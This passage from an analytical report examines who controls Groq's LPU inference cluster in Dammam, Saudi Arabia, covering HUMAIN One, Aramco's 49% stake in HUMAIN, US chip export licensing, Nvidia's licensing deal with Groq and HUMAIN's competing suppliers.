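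On 28 October 2025, Groq (2025) announced that HUMAIN had chosen it to power HUMAIN One, which the companies called an operating system. HUMAIN One is meant to replace separate office applications with a voice interface. Employees say what they want done, and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps) do the work in areas such as human resources, finance and procurement.

Groq's speed is more useful here than in an ordinary chatbot because the delays add up. If a request takes 20 sequential steps and each step requires 500 tokens, a system running at 500 tokens per second finishes in 20 seconds. At 50 tokens per second it takes more than three minutes, which is too long for someone waiting for a spoken reply.

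The announcement shows that Groq's role at HUMAIN had grown beyond hosting other companies' models, since HUMAIN One relied on Saudi Arabia's own Allam. Groq did not give the number of chips or customers, or say whether the product would run in Dammam. Arab News noted that the companies also had not disclosed commercial terms or expected usage for the August launch.

HUMAIN has since taken the same approach with open-weight models from another American company, Reflection AI. *HUMAIN and Reflection AI partner on Saudi sovereign deployment* (The Datatech Times, September 2026) reported that HUMAIN would host Reflection AI's models on infrastructure in the Kingdom and that the two companies were exploring customised versions.

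## Who controls the Saudi capacity now?

When Groq and HUMAIN launched the gpt-oss models in August 2025, Groq was running the Dammam cluster and Aramco probably owned most of it. Since then, Aramco has bought 49% of HUMAIN, and Nvidia has licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder. Several parties now share control of the capacity. The Saudi side has the site and the electricity, Groq runs the machines, Nvidia makes the new LPUs, and the US government decides whether anyone may ship those LPUs to Saudi Arabia.

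### Did HUMAIN get the Groq cluster?

In October 2025, PIF and Aramco signed a non-binding term sheet under which Aramco would take a minority stake in HUMAIN and contribute AI assets and staff, while PIF would keep the majority. The announcement, listed in the US register of foreign agents' filings as *PIF and Aramco agree for Aramco to acquire a significant minority stake* (2025), said the plan would "unify key AI assets" in HUMAIN.

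The deal closed a year later. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Aramco Acquires 49% Stake in HUMAIN* (2026) dates the announcement to 1 November 2026. PIF kept 51%. According to the joint press release, reproduced in Abdel Azim's *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (2026), Aramco is to contribute about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, "in addition to AI, compute, and digital assets". The release doesn't list or value those assets.

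The Groq cluster is probably one of them. When the companies signed the term sheet, Middle East AI News named the 19,000 LPUs and Aramco Digital as relevant assets, but noted that neither company had confirmed what would move. The word "compute" in the final release also fits, since Dammam is Aramco's best-known AI cluster. But Aramco could have contributed other computing, as Computer Weekly reported that it had also agreed to use chips from Cerebras, one of Groq's closest rivals. And if Groq's spending on the first cluster bought it a share of the hardware, Aramco could not hand over that share.

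Whether Aramco or HUMAIN owns the cluster hardly matters to most customers, because the Saudi state controls both companies. It matters more to Groq, because HUMAIN chooses among chip suppliers and, if it now owns the cluster, also owns the machines Groq runs. HUMAIN may also have taken over whatever Aramco still owed under the $1.5 billion commitment, though the press release doesn't mention this.

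Subject to unpublished contract terms, whoever owns the site can cut the power, let Groq's contract lapse or fill the hall with other chips. Running the LPUs without Groq would be harder. Models already compiled for the chips might keep working for a while, but each new model has to go through Groq's compiler.

The Saudi government can also give up some of its legal authority over data centres. MCIT's *KSA's National Service Catalogue for AI Data Centers* (2026) describes a new Global AI Hub Law with three kinds of hub. In a Private Hub, a foreign government runs its own data centre on Saudi soil with diplomatic immunity. An Extended Hub offers similar protection to governments and private operators under an agreement between Saudi Arabia and the foreign state. A Virtual Hub lets a private provider host customers' data under the rules of their home country.

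This is nearly the opposite of HUMAIN's promise to Saudi users in August 2025 that Saudi law would cover everything. The two can coexist because one is for Saudi customers and the other is for foreign ones. A European bank, for example, might be more willing to send data to Dammam if European rules still applied there. There is no sign so far that Groq's site has hub status.

### Why the chips need American permission

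The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later the Commerce Department extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries, including Saudi Arabia, partly because it feared Chinese buyers would get the chips through third countries.

The 2023 rule applies to chips above a certain arithmetic speed, whatever their use. Its main measure multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each number it works on. A data-centre chip needs a licence if it scores 4,800 or more, and some chips with lower scores need one too if their performance is high for their area. Groq's product brief lists the first LPU at up to 750 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a score of 6,000 (750 × 8), compared with about 16,000 for Nvidia's H100. The LPU is therefore above the threshold, even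 though it has very little memory and Groq uses it only for inference.

In 2024 Groq had expected no trouble with export controls, but it did need licences. It told Sophia and Nellis in February 2025 that it had them, but didn't say how many chips they covered. Licences normally specify a quantity, so Groq's statement doesn't show that it could have sent the 181,000 extra LPUs in Ross's plan.

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three groups. Close allies would have been able to buy AI chips freely, countries such as China would have remained cut off, and most of the world, including Saudi Arabia, would have faced national caps on computing power. Companies had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May, the day President Trump arrived in Riyadh and the day after HUMAIN's launch, the Commerce Department said it would rescind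 the rule and not enforce it. That removed the planned caps but left the 2023 licence requirement in place.

The Commerce Department was still approving Saudi purchases individually that November, when it authorised HUMAIN to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* makes the approval conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but doesn't specify them. The statement says the department's export-control bureau was discussing the requirements with HUMAIN and would monitor compliance.

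A GB300 uses roughly two kilowatts, including its share of the rack, so 35,000 would need about 70 megawatts. Fortune (2026) gave HUMAIN's target as 1.9 gigawatts by 2030, and the press release on the Aramco deal raised this to 3 gigawatts. If HUMAIN filled that capacity with chips like the GB300, the 2025 approval would cover between 2% and 4% of it. Washington will therefore have many chances to change its terms as long as the licence requirement lasts.

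The US government keeps some control over the chips after they arrive. US export rules treat a change of end user within a country as a transfer, which can need its own licence. If Aramco handed the LPUs to HUMAIN, it may have needed American approval, depending on who the original licences named. Washington could also stop Groq, an American company, from servicing the machines or sending replacements, but it has no direct way to switch off or retrieve chips already in Dammam.

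### Should the United States allow these exports?

Supporters want the Gulf to build on American technology because switching is expensive once a country has filled its data centres with one company's chips and trained its engineers on that company's software. Groq's history supports this, since it struggled for years to sell a faster chip to customers whose existing systems worked. They argue that if the United States refuses to sell, Saudi Arabia has the money to buy from Huawei, and the cost of switching will then favour China. The Commerce Department made a version of this argument in its November statement, saying the approvals would promote "continued American AI dominance".

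One reply is that the Chinese alternative was weak, at least in 2025, when Chinese chipmakers were struggling to supply their own market. Another is that buying American chips doesn't commit anyone to American AI. Fortune (2025) reported that Aramco had been vocal about using models from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek. GroqCloud itself has offered Chinese models, including Alibaba's Qwen.

Critics worry first about diversion, meaning that chips sold to Saudi Arabia end up in China. Fortune pointed to Saudi agreements with China on defence technology as one reason for concern. The usual answer is that inspectors can count AI servers because they come in large, heavy racks. Counting helps detect large-scale theft, but not a Chinese company renting the chips over the internet. To catch that, someone has to check who the customers are and what they are running.

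They also worry about having so much computing abroad at all. A government that hosts a large share of the world's AI chips could seize them, use them for surveillance or threaten to cut off foreign customers. Licence conditions give the United States some leverage, mostly because the host will want more chips later, so they are less useful against a host that already has enough. Dammam's location is also a physical risk, because the city lies on the Gulf coast, across the water from Iran. Fortune reported in September 2026 that HUMAIN had told Bloomberg the US–Iran war had not delayed its timeline.

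Of these concerns, diversion is much less of a problem with Groq's chips. One GB300 can hold a 70-billion-parameter model, whereas Groq used nine full racks of LPUs to run one. A smuggler would need to move all nine racks and then obtain Groq's compiler. The buyer also couldn't use them to train a frontier model, which many of the controls are meant to prevent.

Remote use is a more serious concern, because inference is what a remote customer would want. Even if a cluster can't train models, customers can use it to run them for cyberattacks or mass surveillance, or to produce text that someone else uses for training. Groq's role as operator is reassuring for Washington, since an American company sees the accounts and can close them. Groq blocks access from Greater China, though a Chinese firm could still try to sign up through a subsidiary elsewhere. If HUMAIN ran the same chips itself, American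 officials would have to rely on HUMAIN's reports.

The Dammam cluster is so small by GPU standards that losing control of it would do little harm. The case for strict conditions is much stronger for the tens of thousands of Nvidia chips that HUMAIN may now buy.

### What Nvidia bought, and what Groq kept

On 24 December 2025 Groq announced that it had licensed its inference technology to Nvidia. The reported price was about $20 billion, nearly three times the valuation investors gave Groq in September. Ross and Sunny Madra left for Nvidia with other staff.

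Groq remained the operator at Dammam after the deal, because Nvidia did not buy Groq, its cloud service or its data centres. Nvidia's licence is non-exclusive, so Groq can still use the technology itself. But the people who had designed the chip, and the executives who had spoken for Groq in Saudi Arabia, moved to Nvidia.

Groq took about six months to settle on a new plan. In June 2026 it raised $650 million, in a round led by the investment firms Disruptive and Infinitum, to build what Groq (2026) called an "AI inference cloud". In the same release, Groq mentioned existing investors who "elected to reinvest", which suggests that it had paid much of Nvidia's money out to its shareholders. That would explain why Groq needed to raise more so soon after signing a $20 billion deal. Adam Winter is now chief executive, and Alex Davis, who runs Disruptive, chairs the board.

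In August Groq raised another $350 million in a round again led by Disruptive, with Nvidia planning to take part. Groq said it had 13 data centres with 54 megawatts of capacity and expected to pass 200 megawatts in 2027 (Groq, 2026), though Deutscher (2026) puts current capacity at 57 megawatts in *AI cloud operator Groq raises $350M more in funding*. Groq called itself Groq, Inc. in its June release but Groq LLC in the August one, where it also described the round as a Series A, the usual name for a start-up's first large round. It did not say in either release which legal entity holds the Saudi contracts.

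Groq is filling its sites with hardware that it now has to buy from Nvidia. Nvidia's 256-chip LPX racks use the Groq 3 LPU, a new chip based on Groq's design, and Nvidia intends them to work alongside its Rubin GPUs. Deutscher explains that the GPUs handle attention, the part of the model that works out which earlier words matter for the next one, while the LPUs handle the feed-forward networks, which store much of what the model learned in training. This split suits the chips' memories because attention needs a record of the conversation that grows with the text, while the feed-forward weights stay the same size.

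About 34 of the new racks would match the memory of the roughly 300 racks at Dammam. Groq said in June that it would use the new money to fit out its "existing footprint" with LPX systems, so Dammam could be upgraded. But an upgrade would probably need new export licences, and neither of Groq's 2026 releases mentions any. It would also weaken one of the arguments for treating Groq's site leniently, because the Rubin GPUs that accompany the LPUs can train models.

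Nvidia can't turn off the LPUs already in Dammam or see customers' requests, but it can decide how soon Groq gets new LPUs and at what price. Once its investment goes through, Nvidia will be Groq's supplier, licensee and shareholder, while also selling chips directly to HUMAIN.

Groq very probably still runs the Dammam site. A Groq forum answer online in March 2026 lists Saudi Arabia among the five countries where the company has data centres, and both of its funding releases that year include the Middle East. Groq has never publicised another site in the region. However, it hasn't named Dammam in either release or said how many of the original chips are still in use.

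### HUMAIN's other suppliers

When HUMAIN chose Groq in May 2025, Dammam had one of the Kingdom's few large AI clusters. By late 2026 HUMAIN had several larger suppliers, and Amazon's cloud division, AWS, was about to open its own Saudi data centres.

| Supplier | Status in late 2026 | Announced capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Groq | Running since February 2025 | 19,000 LPUs |
| AMD | First systems live | Up to 250 MW more from 2027; up to 1 GW by 2030 |
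| Nvidia | US approval for up to 35,000 chips in 2025 | 84 MW expansion announced in October 2026 |
| Qualcomm | Start planned for 2026 | 200 MW |
| AWS | Opening planned for December 2026 | Three data-centre zones, about $5.3 billion |

Groq has not published the power use of the Dammam cluster, but Ross has estimated that a billion tokens per second would take 600 megawatts. At that rate, the original target of 5.28 million tokens per second would take roughly 3 megawatts. Even if the real figure were three times that, it would be less than 10. Groq's total of 54 megawatts across 13 sites is consistent with this, averaging about 4 megawatts per site. All the data centres in Saudi Arabia had a combined 467 megawatts in early 2026, according to official figures in Fortune, so Groq accounts for perhaps 1% or 2%.

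AMD has made the most visible progress. TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that AMD's systems are serving HUMAIN customers "in the Kingdom and beyond". According to Evertiq, the planned 250 megawatts would belong to a joint venture between AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN. That addition would be more than four times Groq's current worldwide capacity.

Nvidia's latest expansion is smaller. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of the 84 megawatts are for an unnamed American customer. Qualcomm competes with Groq most directly, because HUMAIN also chose Qualcomm's chips for inference. Qualcomm's 200 megawatts were due to start arriving in 2026, but a planned start doesn't show that the chips are running.

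AWS is a different kind of rival, since it sells cloud services directly to Saudi companies. Combs (2026), in *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco*, reported that AWS's Saudi service was ready to launch in 2026, and ServerNews' *Саудовскую Аравию превращают в крупный ИИ-хаб* (2026) gave December as the date. Companies that must keep their data in the Kingdom will then be able to choose a provider they may already use elsewhere. Groq can still offer faster answers, but much of its appeal in 2025 came from being one of the few local options.

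It is not clear whether HUMAIN still regards Groq as a supplier. When HUMAIN launched HUMAIN One in October 2025, it presented Groq as a strategic partner, along with the consultancy EY and the software company Replit. Groq's two funding releases in 2026 mention neither HUMAIN nor Saudi Arabia. The omission is weak evidence of a break, because the releases don't name any other customers either, but Saudi Arabia had been central to what Groq told investors a year earlier.

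HUMAIN also no longer needs Groq to get LPUs. It could order LPX racks from Nvidia, which already supplies it, and run them itself if it had the licences. Groq would then be selling mainly its experience, part of which comes from Dammam. In June, Groq said it believed its engineering team was the only one in the world that had operated LPUs at scale.
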